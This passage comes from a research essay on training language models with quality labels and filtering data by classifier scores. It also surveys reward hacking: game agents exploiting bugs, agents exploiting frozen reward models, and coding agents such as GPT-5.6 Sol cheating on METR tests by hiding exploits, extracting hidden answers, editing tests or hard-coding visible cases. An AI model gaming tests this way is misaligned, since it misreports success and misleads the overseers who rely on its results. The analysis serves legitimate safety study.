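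Toxicity is also relatively easy to judge, since a reader can usually recognize an insult in a short passage. But agreement among the raters was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Truthfulness, medical advice and complex code are harder to judge, and a flattering or confident answer may fool both the labeling model and the people who trained it. The ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues provide little evidence about those cases.

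### Quark: asking for the top fifth again and again

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, use quality tags in a loop. Their method starts with an ordinary pretrained model and repeats three steps:

1. Generate text, score it and add it to a pool. After the first round, the prompt includes the tag for the best scores.
2. Sort the pool by score and divide it into equal groups, each with its own tag. The toxicity and sentiment experiments used five groups.
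3. Train the model to produce the text in each group when given that group's tag, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The training objective for a text y from group k, written in response to prompt x, is

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta\bigr)$$

where r_k is the tag, p_θ is the model in training, p₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models at each token.

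The best tag always covers the top fifth of the pool, but that fifth becomes more selective relative to the original output as the model improves. If each round used only new text and the model learned perfectly, the top fifth after three rounds would correspond to the top 0.8% of the original output. Quark moves more slowly because older text stays in the pool and the penalty restrains the model. Still, an exploit that scored well could grow from round to round, as in the earlier example of repeated imitation.

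Perspective supplied both the training scores and the automatic toxicity measure. By that measure, Quark reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries from 52.0% to 3.5%. Lu and colleagues also showed people pairs of texts, one from Quark and one from another method, and asked which was less toxic. For most pairs, the raters had no preference. The table gives the results for prompts like those used in training.

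| Compared with | Chance of toxic text, by Perspective (Quark: 3.5%) | People found Quark less toxic | People found the other less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the original model | 52.0% | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 20% | 8% |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 14% | 10% |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 12% | 12% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 12% | 12% |

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts steer a model while it writes. DAPT continues training on selected text, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

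Human raters also judged Quark's output less toxic than the original model's, but their ratings don't confirm the size of every difference in Perspective's scores. By Perspective's measure, DAPT produced toxic text ten times as often as Quark, yet people preferred the two equally often. This is partly because Perspective's figure counts the worst of 25 texts, while the raters compared single texts, most of which were harmless. On prompts for creative writing, people favored Quark over all six alternatives, including DAPT by 16% to 10%.

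The sentiment experiment gave clearer results. When Quark had to continue negative prompts in a positive way, a separate classifier rated 46.6% of its continuations as positive, compared with none of GPT-2's. People found Quark's text more positive in 58% of pairs and GPT-2's in 4%. They also rated Quark's text as more fluent and more relevant on average, so its scores didn't come from just stringing positive words together.

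Unlike the single-round tagging experiment, Quark included a human check on the requested output. This check covers the average text, but a few hundred comparisons could easily miss a rare exploit.

### Several scores at once

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies conditional training to chat assistants. A model first learns from human ratings to predict several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and humor. It then labels a larger set of conversations, and the assistant learns to write responses that match the labels. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version in which a model with 13 billion parameters rated nine attributes from 0 to 4, and the assistant had 70 billion parameters.

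A 4 is the top of the scale, but how extreme a target it is depends on how often the labeler gives one. Asking for several high ratings at once can make the target much stricter. If a fifth of responses earned the top rating on each of three independent attributes, only 0.8% would earn all three. Real attributes are usually related, so the actual share would probably be larger.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method doesn't force responses to match the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the trained model and adjusts the model toward the ideal conditional distribution. A closer match to that distribution also reproduces the labeler's mistakes more exactly, as with any conditional training.

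Another team's version of SteerLM performed badly on a test that didn't use the attribute scores. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that this version's output drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The original SteerLM may not have the same problem, because it used different labels and training data. High perplexity also indicates that the text was strange, but not necessarily that it fooled the labeler.

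The same paper proposes replacing numerical labels with written feedback. In its dialogue experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the feedback, and the resulting model's perplexity was close to that of a standard method for learning from preferences. Written feedback can identify a fault that a single score would hide, such as a polite answer to the wrong question. But the labeler is still a language model, and if it praises a bad response, that praise enters the training data. Written feedback also has no fixed scale, so a developer would have to count how often a comment occurs to know how extreme it is to request it. The perplexity result shows that the model stayed close to ordinary text, but it doesn't independently measure the model's helpfulness.

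### Labels in larger training runs

Korbak and colleagues mention in the later version of their paper that Google's PaLM 2 achieved good toxicity results with control tokens in only a fraction of its training data. This suggests that the method can work in a large commercial model without labeling every sentence. They don't say which labeler assigned the tokens or how strict the target was, and they cite no human ratings of the output, so the result adds little evidence about whether the labeler mistook toxic text for acceptable text.

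More recent work often combines labels with other measures. Castillo and colleagues describe a 2025 approach by Maini and colleagues that uses harmfulness tags with filtering, rewritten text and examples of refusals. Even if a model trained this way were safer, the tags might not be the reason, and requesting the safest tag might not be better than requesting a moderate one.

Castillo and colleagues' own method uses labels for content instead of quality. They ran the training text through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to help discard unclear or inconsistent features, then grouped the rest into 844 labels for their larger model, which has about 3 billion parameters. For each stretch of text, the labels could mark a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified.

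The labels enter through a separate network that the main model can read but not alter. This is meant to stop text in the prompt from overriding the labels, as the email addresses did in the earlier attack. The researchers also joined pieces of different documents during training, so that the preceding text was less useful for predicting what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

Training gives a model much less incentive to use a single "good" tag. If 5% of sentences receive the tag, it carries at most 0.29 bits of information per sentence on average, so a model that ignored it would predict its training text almost as well.

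Castillo and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to requests than comparable open models did to prompting or direct changes to their internal activity, while remaining fluent. It also held up better against hostile prompts. These results concern control, so they don't show that a quality label would be harder to exploit in this design. The targets could be very selective, since the researchers kept features that appeared in as few as 0.001% of text segments.

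A model that follows its labels exactly may still not write what the user asked for, because a label's description is a poor guide to its effect on the text. Users can describe the behavior they want in a sentence, and the system looks for labels with similar descriptions. The researchers compared the labels chosen this way with settings fitted to examples of the behavior and found a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. A learned correction raised it to 0.41.

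## Experiments that filter training text by a quality score

Filtering text by score ideally gives the same output as conditioning on "at least t", so experiments with filters are evidence about strict labels. They also have an advantage over most experiments with tags, because researchers usually judge a filter by how well the trained model answers test questions, and the labeler doesn't grade the answers.

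Filtering is only partly comparable to conditional training, because it loses whatever the model could have learned from the rejected text. Test scores also measure how much a model can learn from a whole set of documents, whereas true quality, V, belongs to a single item. A model learns less from a thousand excellent articles on one subject than from a thousand on different subjects. If test scores fall as a filter gets stricter, the documents the labeler selects may be worse, too similar to each other, or so few that the model has to train on them repeatedly.

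### An early decline

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao (2021) tested the common belief that stricter filtering always gives better training data. Gao copied OpenAI's filtering method for GPT-3. The labeler was fastText, a simple and fast text classifier. It learned to tell ordinary pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from pages in OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. It gave a page a high score if the page resembled those in OpenWebText2.

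The filter compares each score with a random threshold, so some low-scoring pages survive. A page with score s stays with probability

$$\Pr(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{(2-s)^{\alpha}}$$

where α sets the strictness. At α = 8, the filter keeps every page with a score of 1, about 4% of pages with a score of 0.5 and one in 256 pages with a score of 0. Gao used six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. OpenAI's filter had discarded about 98.7%.

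For each setting, Gao collected 40 GB of filtered text, drawing on more raw pages when the filter was stricter. He then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for the same number of steps and tested them on 13 tasks. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. Several tasks showed no clear trend because the scores were noisy or close to guessing. Most of the others rose and then fell, and on almost every task the most heavily filtered model was not the best. The error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

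The best strictness varied by task, so Gao suspected that the filter was throwing out whole kinds of useful text. He trained another classifier to tell books from OpenWebText pages and applied it to each training set. The share of book-like text stayed about level until the filter discarded 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. It should have grown as junk disappeared if the filter favored good writing in general. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, began to drop when the filter discarded about 80%. Text resembling medical abstracts started to disappear even earlier, slightly before the main drop in accuracy on medical questions.

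This check probably overstates the loss. The second classifier measures whether a page looks more like a book than like OpenWebText, so replacing ambiguous junk with pages typical of OpenWebText would lower the average score even if no book-like page disappeared. The timing of the drop, which matches that of the test scores, is more convincing than its size.

Gao speculates that the cause is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Independent normal errors can't fully explain a decline, since with them a stricter target still gives better items. Something else must contribute, such as errors that depend on the type of text. Gao found errors of this kind when he checked, with good books and medical writing scoring too low, but he didn't look for bad pages that scored too high. He also warns that the effect may not appear with other classifiers, reference texts or tasks.

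### Heavy filters that improve results

Later filters discarded as much text as Gao's and still helped. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes two public collections of web text. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens after basic cleaning. FineWeb-Edu keeps the 1.3 trillion that a classifier rated as educational and discards the rest, about 91%.

To build the classifier, the researchers had the language model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They trained a small model to predict these scores and used it to rate the whole collection. The researchers compared two models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a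 multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC's science questions.

The improvement varied across tests and kinds of text. The researchers set the minimum score at 3 because it gave the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. FineWeb-Edu contains more text on education and history than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better than the FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting general web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African-American English.

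The same project also found a case where removing duplicates, which usually improves training data, kept the worse text. The researchers removed duplicates across 96 snapshots of the web, starting with the newest. In one snapshot from 2013, this left only about 10% of the text, the part with no copy in any later snapshot. A model trained on that text performed worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The unique pages contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

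In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many filters in controlled experiments. They started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, cleaned the text with fixed rules, removed duplicates and scored the rest with fastText, the same type of classifier that Gao used. Their classifier favored text resembling OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), whereas Gao's favored web pages resembling OpenWebText2. They kept the top-scoring 10%.

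The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. The Core score averages results on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. Guessing on MMLU gets about 25%.

| Text that the classifier favors | Share kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
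| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

With the best classifier, the strictest threshold gave the highest Core score. Changing the reference text affected the score more than halving the share of text kept. RefinedWeb, an existing dataset cleaned only by rules and deduplication, scored 36.9 on Core at the same scale, so the filters based on Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 alone seem to have been worse than no classifier. The comparison is inexact because those filters ran on the team's own reproduction of RefinedWeb.

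The final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the raw text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on it scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, because in a smaller training run, removing text that overlapped with MMLU raised the score from 51.8% to 52.7%.

Li and colleagues don't report thresholds below 10% in this comparison, so performance could peak at a stricter threshold. If the same 1.6% of text survived at the scale in the table, the filter left about 124 billion tokens for a training run of 138 billion. A much stricter filter would have required repeating the same text several times in training.

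Newer filters have also outperformed weaker selection methods. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a significant improvement over random sampling on eight tasks, using Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports that another educational filter scored higher on average than FineWeb-Edu, with gains of roughly three to five points on ARC and HellaSwag. That comparison used a single training run for each dataset, and the gains varied by task. Discarding 90% of web text therefore does not always cause the decline that Gao found.

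### What the classifier's score measures

A study from Apple explains how a filter can improve test scores without finding text that resembles its model of good writing. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released their results in 2025 and published the final version at the ICML conference in 2026. They studied classifiers that learn to tell a small high-quality set from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

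$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{HQ}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities are how likely x is to appear in the high-quality set and on the web. The ranking depends on the ratio between them. Suppose that clear explanations make up 2% of the high-quality set and 1% of the web, while numbered quiz answers make up 0.1% of the high-quality set and 0.001% of the web. Explanations are 20 times as common in the high-quality set, but they score only 0.67 and quiz answers score 0.99. A strict filter keeps the quiz answers and discards the explanations.

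Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered at different strictness levels, always keeping enough documents to avoid repeating any. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose with stricter filtering. The exception was a classifier based on mathematical web pages, for which accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected text was too specialized.

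The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the high-quality set itself. Except when that set was ARC-Easy, predictions improved and then got worse as the filter became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filter. When they divided one high-quality set into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering kept improving predictions of the top-scoring part but made predictions of the lowest-scoring part much worse. The lowest-scoring part looked more like ordinary web text, so a strict filter removed similar pages from the training data.

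This narrowing can be useful. In another experiment, the researchers took the top 20% of web text according to one classifier and treated it as a new high-quality set, large enough to train on directly. They then trained a second classifier to recognize that set and kept the top 1% of web text by its score. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the high-quality set. The result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped. It is weaker evidence that filtering beats carefully chosen text, because the high-quality set was itself filtered web text rather than a hand-picked collection.

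To test whether the score measures quality more generally, they compared it with damage they could control. They scrambled the token order in a known share of documents, from none to all, trained a model on each mixture, and tested every model on every mixture. Models trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted a dirtier mixture better than the model trained on that mixture did. The main exception was the model trained with no scrambled text. The effect appears because real training is imperfect and models learn more easily from clean text. With perfect training, the model trained on the test distribution would always do best.

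Classifier scores produced a different pattern. When the researchers sorted web text into bands by score, models trained on average-scoring bands predicted held-out text from the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% itself. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied. However, accuracy on ARC-Easy had generally improved with stricter filtering.

The researchers also found a clear labeling error. OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, has shorter documents than typical web text, so a classifier trained on it learned to give short documents high scores. Choosing different OpenOrca documents did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers used shorter web pages as the classifier's examples of ordinary text.

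### Large models and scarce data

Filtering makes most sense when there is more text than a developer has the computing power to train on. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite case, in which computing power is plentiful and text is limited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 50.4% and 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models on each version for as many passes as was useful.

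The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest prediction loss. The researchers measured loss on three cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu, so the test did not favor training on raw web pages.

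Repetition is a large part of this result. The strictest version, made with the DataComp-LM filter, had only about 14 million tokens. A training run of 10 billion tokens would repeat it about 700 times, compared with 15 times for the full sample. To test the effect of repetition, Mohri and colleagues enlarged the strict version to 100 million tokens, and it still performed worse than the unfiltered sample. The unfiltered sample was still almost seven times as large, so the test only reduced the imbalance.

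Another experiment shows that a large model can learn from bad text. The researchers added web documents with shuffled words to the original sample, in amounts up to eight times its size. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them at every amount except the largest. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still places "France" near "Paris". Strings of random letters contain no such information, but they did little harm to large models.

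Text that looks good but is false would be more dangerous. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn it. In an idealized model of prediction, they work out when a filter helps with such errors:

$$\text{gain} = -\ln\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{F}{T}\right)$$

P is the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer. The filter keeps a share T of the right examples and a share F of the wrong ones. The gain is the reduction in prediction loss. If P is 0.9 and the filter keeps 10% of the right examples and 5% of the wrong ones, the gain is 0.05. If a stricter filter still keeps 5% of the wrong examples but only 1% of the right ones, the loss rises by 0.34. The strict "best" label in the earlier invented example failed in the same way.

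A small search of Common Crawl suggested that plain falsehoods are uncommon. For four subjects in MMLU, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered documents that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The ratio is a rough estimate because the documents were found by keyword and classified by a language model.

The researchers still expect filtering to be important when computing power is limited. The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew faster than the amount of text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's method after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after ten passes through a 10-billion-token one. For the full 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that this would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 2,000 times the largest training run they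 cite.

### Labeling errors, lost variety and repetition

Repetition can't explain the decline in Gao's experiment, because every training set was the same size and every model trained for the same number of steps. It also can't explain the poor results for the top 5% in the Apple study, which avoided repeated text. Repetition matters most in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, where strict filters left very little text to train on.

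Most of the decline Gao found probably came from the labeler. In the DataComp-LM comparison, with the same share of text kept, type of classifier and amount of training, changing the reference text from OpenWebText2 to instructions and explanations raised the Core score from 34.7 to 41.0. Gao's classifier also favored text like OpenWebText2, and a filter that treats this resemblance as quality systematically misjudges other good text.

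Those mistakes account for part of the loss of variety. If a classifier mislabels most good novels as low quality, the training set loses fiction. More variety doesn't always help, though. When Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other sources to several web datasets, the weaker datasets improved, but the Core score of their own filtered dataset fell from 31.1 to 29.9 in tests with a smaller model.

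None of these experiments shows that the top-scoring pages are mostly junk that scored well because of classifier errors. The researchers measured results after training and did not count how many of those pages were junk. Having people read the pages might not settle the question, since Li and colleagues found human judgments of limited use for identifying good training text. The best-supported explanation for the declines is that strict filters keep too narrow a range of text.

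Repetition is less of a concern in conditional training, because the model trains on all the text whatever its label. But conditioning on the best label still narrows the output, as it does when a toxicity classifier underrates some dialects. If the labeler underrated medical abstracts, the model would rarely produce one when conditioned on the best label, and a labeler that rated short documents too highly would make the output shorter.

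## Observed cases of high scores earned through bugs

Unlike the filtering experiments, video games have produced scales with mostly exploits at the top, because scoring code awards points for whatever triggers it. The best-known cases, from 2016 to 2018, involve agents that learned simple games. More recently, coding agents, which write and run software on their own, have earned high scores by cheating on much harder tasks.

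### A million points in Qbert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play Atari games. This method makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a network, plays one game with each, combines the best copies into a new network and repeats.

In Qbert, the player hops between platforms to complete each level. The researchers trained three networks and tested each on 30 games. Two averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. The third averaged 263,242 because it had found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in a way that looked random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game then made the platforms blink instead of moving on to the second level, and awarded close to a million points before the time limit.

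The bug worked in only 8 of the 30 games, and the other 22 had low scores. If someone labeled these games with their scores, the eight highest labels would all go to games where the bug worked, and they would be far above the rest.

Another Qbert network earned points without exploiting a bug. It jumped off the platform when an enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed and died. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it repeated the cycle instead of finishing the level.

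### A boat that never finished the race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to OpenAI, nobody could score as high by completing the course normally.

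The game's code worked as written. The high score was a labeling error only because the researchers had assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

One suggested remedy was to learn from human players, since the vast majority would try to finish the course. A return-conditioned policy trained on those players' games and asked for their best score would probably race. If it were trained on the agent's games instead, asking for the best score would make it circle in the lagoon.

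### A frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agent's reward was the prediction of a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long. In most experiments, software made the comparisons using the real game score, so the researchers could check what the reward model had learned.

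Normally, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the agent improved. In a separate test, the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the training curves, in which the predicted return rises while the game score falls sharply.

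If someone had recorded this agent's training and labeled every episode with its predicted return, the highest labels would have gone to late episodes, after the game score had collapsed. A policy conditioned on the highest return would have learned to imitate the agent's worst play.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When annotators kept giving feedback, they could mark down an exploit once the agent began to use it regularly. Conditional training usually relies on a fixed set of labels, so it lacks this correction unless the developer relabels the data.

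A high score also doesn't show whether the player cheated or found a clever solution. The best Breakout network in the evolution experiment earned many points quickly by making a hole in the wall of bricks and shooting the ball through it. Ibarz and colleagues rate human demonstrations of Breakout as low quality partly because the demonstrations lack this trick. Leike and colleagues similarly cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favor. A rule that discards all surprising high scores would discard such discoveries too.

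### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted cheating.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, a public model that METR tested hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, the same model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

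| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. One reason is that its test suite contains few long tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

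Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed the model's software abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. The highest estimate therefore probably reflects cheating much more than skill. The lowest estimate could also be too high, since METR can only mark down the cheating it detects.

### What a "passed" label would contain

Developers can turn runs like these into training data by labeling each one "passed" or "failed". If the automatic tests assign the labels, "passed" covers every run that satisfied the tests, by whatever means. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts that appear in recorded software tasks, including these:

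- The agent changes the tests or their expected results.
- It writes code that works only for the visible tests, for example by checking for a particular file name.
- It reasons about hidden tests or the grading process when deciding on its final changes.
- It searches for the exact wording of the problem to find a published solution.

A run that shows these behaviors may still have value. In one recorded case, an agent working on the web framework Django added a new test file despite an instruction not to change the tests. An extra test file doesn't make broken code pass, so the repair might have been correct.

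The share of cheating among the passing runs depends on how hard the tasks are. If s is the share of all runs that pass honestly and c is the share that pass by cheating, then

$$p(\text{cheating} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{c}{c+s}$$

If 90% of runs on easy tasks pass honestly and 1% pass by cheating, cheating makes up about 1% of the runs labeled "passed". If 1% of runs on hard tasks pass honestly and 5% pass by cheating, cheating makes up 83% of them. The tests are equally easy to fool in both cases, but honest successes are much rarer on the hard tasks.

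METR's results suggest that this happens in practice. When METR discarded the runs with cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so any run that passed one of those tasks must have involved cheating. A developer training a model for long tasks would find these runs especially attractive, because they look like rare successes on the hardest problems.

### How often coding agents pass without solving the task

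Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and counted solutions that contained the answers to specific test cases. The agents produced such solutions for 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% of 145 unambiguous problems, and for four, three and two of nine ambiguous problems (44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%). Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. The paper found no significant trend over time, although newer models find the same problems easier and may therefore have less reason to cheat.

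ImpossibleBench, a 2025 test, is at the other extreme because its tasks have no honest way to pass. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models reached cheating rates of 76% on the realistic versions of ImpossibleBench. In the formula above, s is zero for such tasks, so every run labeled "passed" is a cheat even if the model rarely cheats.

*SpecBench* (2026) looks at longer programming projects. Each project has visible tests, which check features separately, and hidden tests, which combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was larger for smaller models, and it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

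*SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, its term for passing tests while departing from what the user wants. Khalifa and colleagues object that ordinary mistakes can also produce code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones. They are right about how to interpret an agent's behavior, but the distinction matters less for training labels, because a "passed" label on broken code is wrong whether the agent cheated or overlooked something.

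Cheating doesn't always earn the good label. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares how often models win with and without various exploits. Reading a hidden solution file reliably helped them win. Exploiting bugs in an environment's logic had less consistent effects, partly because models did not always know how to use a bug to win. An exploit that rarely leads to success makes up a smaller share of the passing runs than of all runs.

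### Requesting a record score

If every recorded run with a given score used a bug, a request for that score is also a request to use the bug, even if the user doesn't know the bug exists. In CoastRunners, this applies to any score too high to reach by completing the course normally.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 games of Qbert. Ten used the bug and scored over 900,000, and the others were honest and scored under 20,000. Only those ten games match a request for at least 900,000, so ideal conditioning produces the bug every time. It would do the same if the log contained one such game or 10,000. In the earlier table of exploits, honest items still made up 6% of the output at the strictest target, but here no honest game meets the target. The selected fraction q equals the share of games that used the bug, so the 1/q limit on an exploit's growth still allows the bug to reach 100% of the output.

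A real model also has to learn the exploit from its data, so it matters whether the exploit is absent, rare or common there.

If the training data doesn't include the exploit, it has no example that matches a request for a million points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training does not constrain what a policy does when a user asks for a return far above those in the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the control that decision transformers give over the level of reward as an advantage, but warns that a careless user could easily request far more ability than the model has. The earlier robot experiments suggest that the policy would usually either perform badly or ignore the target. It would be unlikely to find the Qbert bug, which requires completing a level and then making a series of unusual jumps.

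A clean log offers less protection when the model is a language model. Its base distribution also reflects earlier training data, such as descriptions of how programmers cheat on tests, so it may be able to produce an exploit that none of the recorded runs used.

A model that conditioned perfectly on the requested score would reproduce even a rare exploit if nothing else had earned that score. A real model may have too few examples to copy the exploit well. A Qbert network might learn from ten games of seemingly random jumps only to jump around and lose. Even the network that found the bug exploited it successfully in only about a quarter of its games, so reaching the requested score also depended on a favorable start. Some exploits are much easier to learn, because a language model can already write them, such as a one-line change that makes a test always return "true".

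Reinforcement learning can fail to learn a rare exploit that strict conditioning would select. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models against language-model judges that could be fooled into accepting wrong answers. In one run, a model without special preparation used the exploit under study in only 5 of 76,800 sampled answers, so at most 5 of the 300 training steps could have rewarded it, and its use never spread. If only those five answers had earned the best label, ideal conditioning on that label would have produced only the exploit. If 10% of answers had earned the label, the exploit would have made up less than 0.1% of the output.

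A model can learn a common exploit well because it has many examples. Recordings of the trained CoastRunners agent would mostly show it circling, so a model would copy that even without a target score. When only some of the recorded runs use the exploit, a high target score makes the model use it more often, as long as the exploit scores better than honest play.

### The test that nobody seems to have published

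In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), Marks proposed testing whether an online decision transformer would find the Qbert bug, how long that would take, and whether the behavior would appear suddenly or gradually. This type of model learns first from recorded games and then from games it plays itself.

Marks expected a model trained only on human games to avoid exploits, because people rarely use them and the model imitates people. Training on its own games could weaken this protection. If the model used an exploit once and recorded a high score, the exploit would become part of its training data and could come to look normal over many rounds. Marks thought this might happen slowly enough for people to notice and intervene, but presented the argument as tentative.

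As of October 2026, no results from this test appear to have been published. The test would also address a slightly different question, since it starts with data that don't contain the bug. To test conditioning itself, a researcher could mix games that use the bug with ordinary games in known proportions, train a return-conditioned policy on each mixture and count how often the bug appears at each requested score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues released their training code, so it should be feasible to produce the recordings.

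*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) studies a similar problem. It trains decision transformers on recordings with random or deliberately harmful changes to the rewards and other data. A corrupted reward differs from what the game actually gave, so a policy that copies the episode won't earn the recorded reward, and its score in the real game will reveal the problem. An exploit does earn its high score in the real game, so an ordinary evaluation would count it as a success.

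Marks also proposed experiments in gridworlds, small artificial environments with known flaws in their rewards. In one, an agent that is supposed to water tomatoes can put a bucket on its head instead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used such environments, the AI Safety Gridworlds, to train language models of up to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. The models still exploited the rewards when they were larger, were prompted differently or were trained with several changes to the method. These agents maximized reward instead of responding to a requested score, so the result doesn't show what a return-conditioned policy would do.

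A test with current agents would need two scores for every run. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a suitable design. The agent can see one scorer and, in some tasks, edit it, while a separate evaluator recalculates the result using data that the agent can't reach. Researchers could train a model on runs labeled by the visible scorer, then use the separate evaluator to score the runs the model produces when asked for each label.

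### Training on runs that passed

The closest published evidence comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who studied the common practice of keeping only successful runs for training. In their arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the code that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing it to an easier one, or by making the checker accept any answer. The researchers can still check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know which passes are real.

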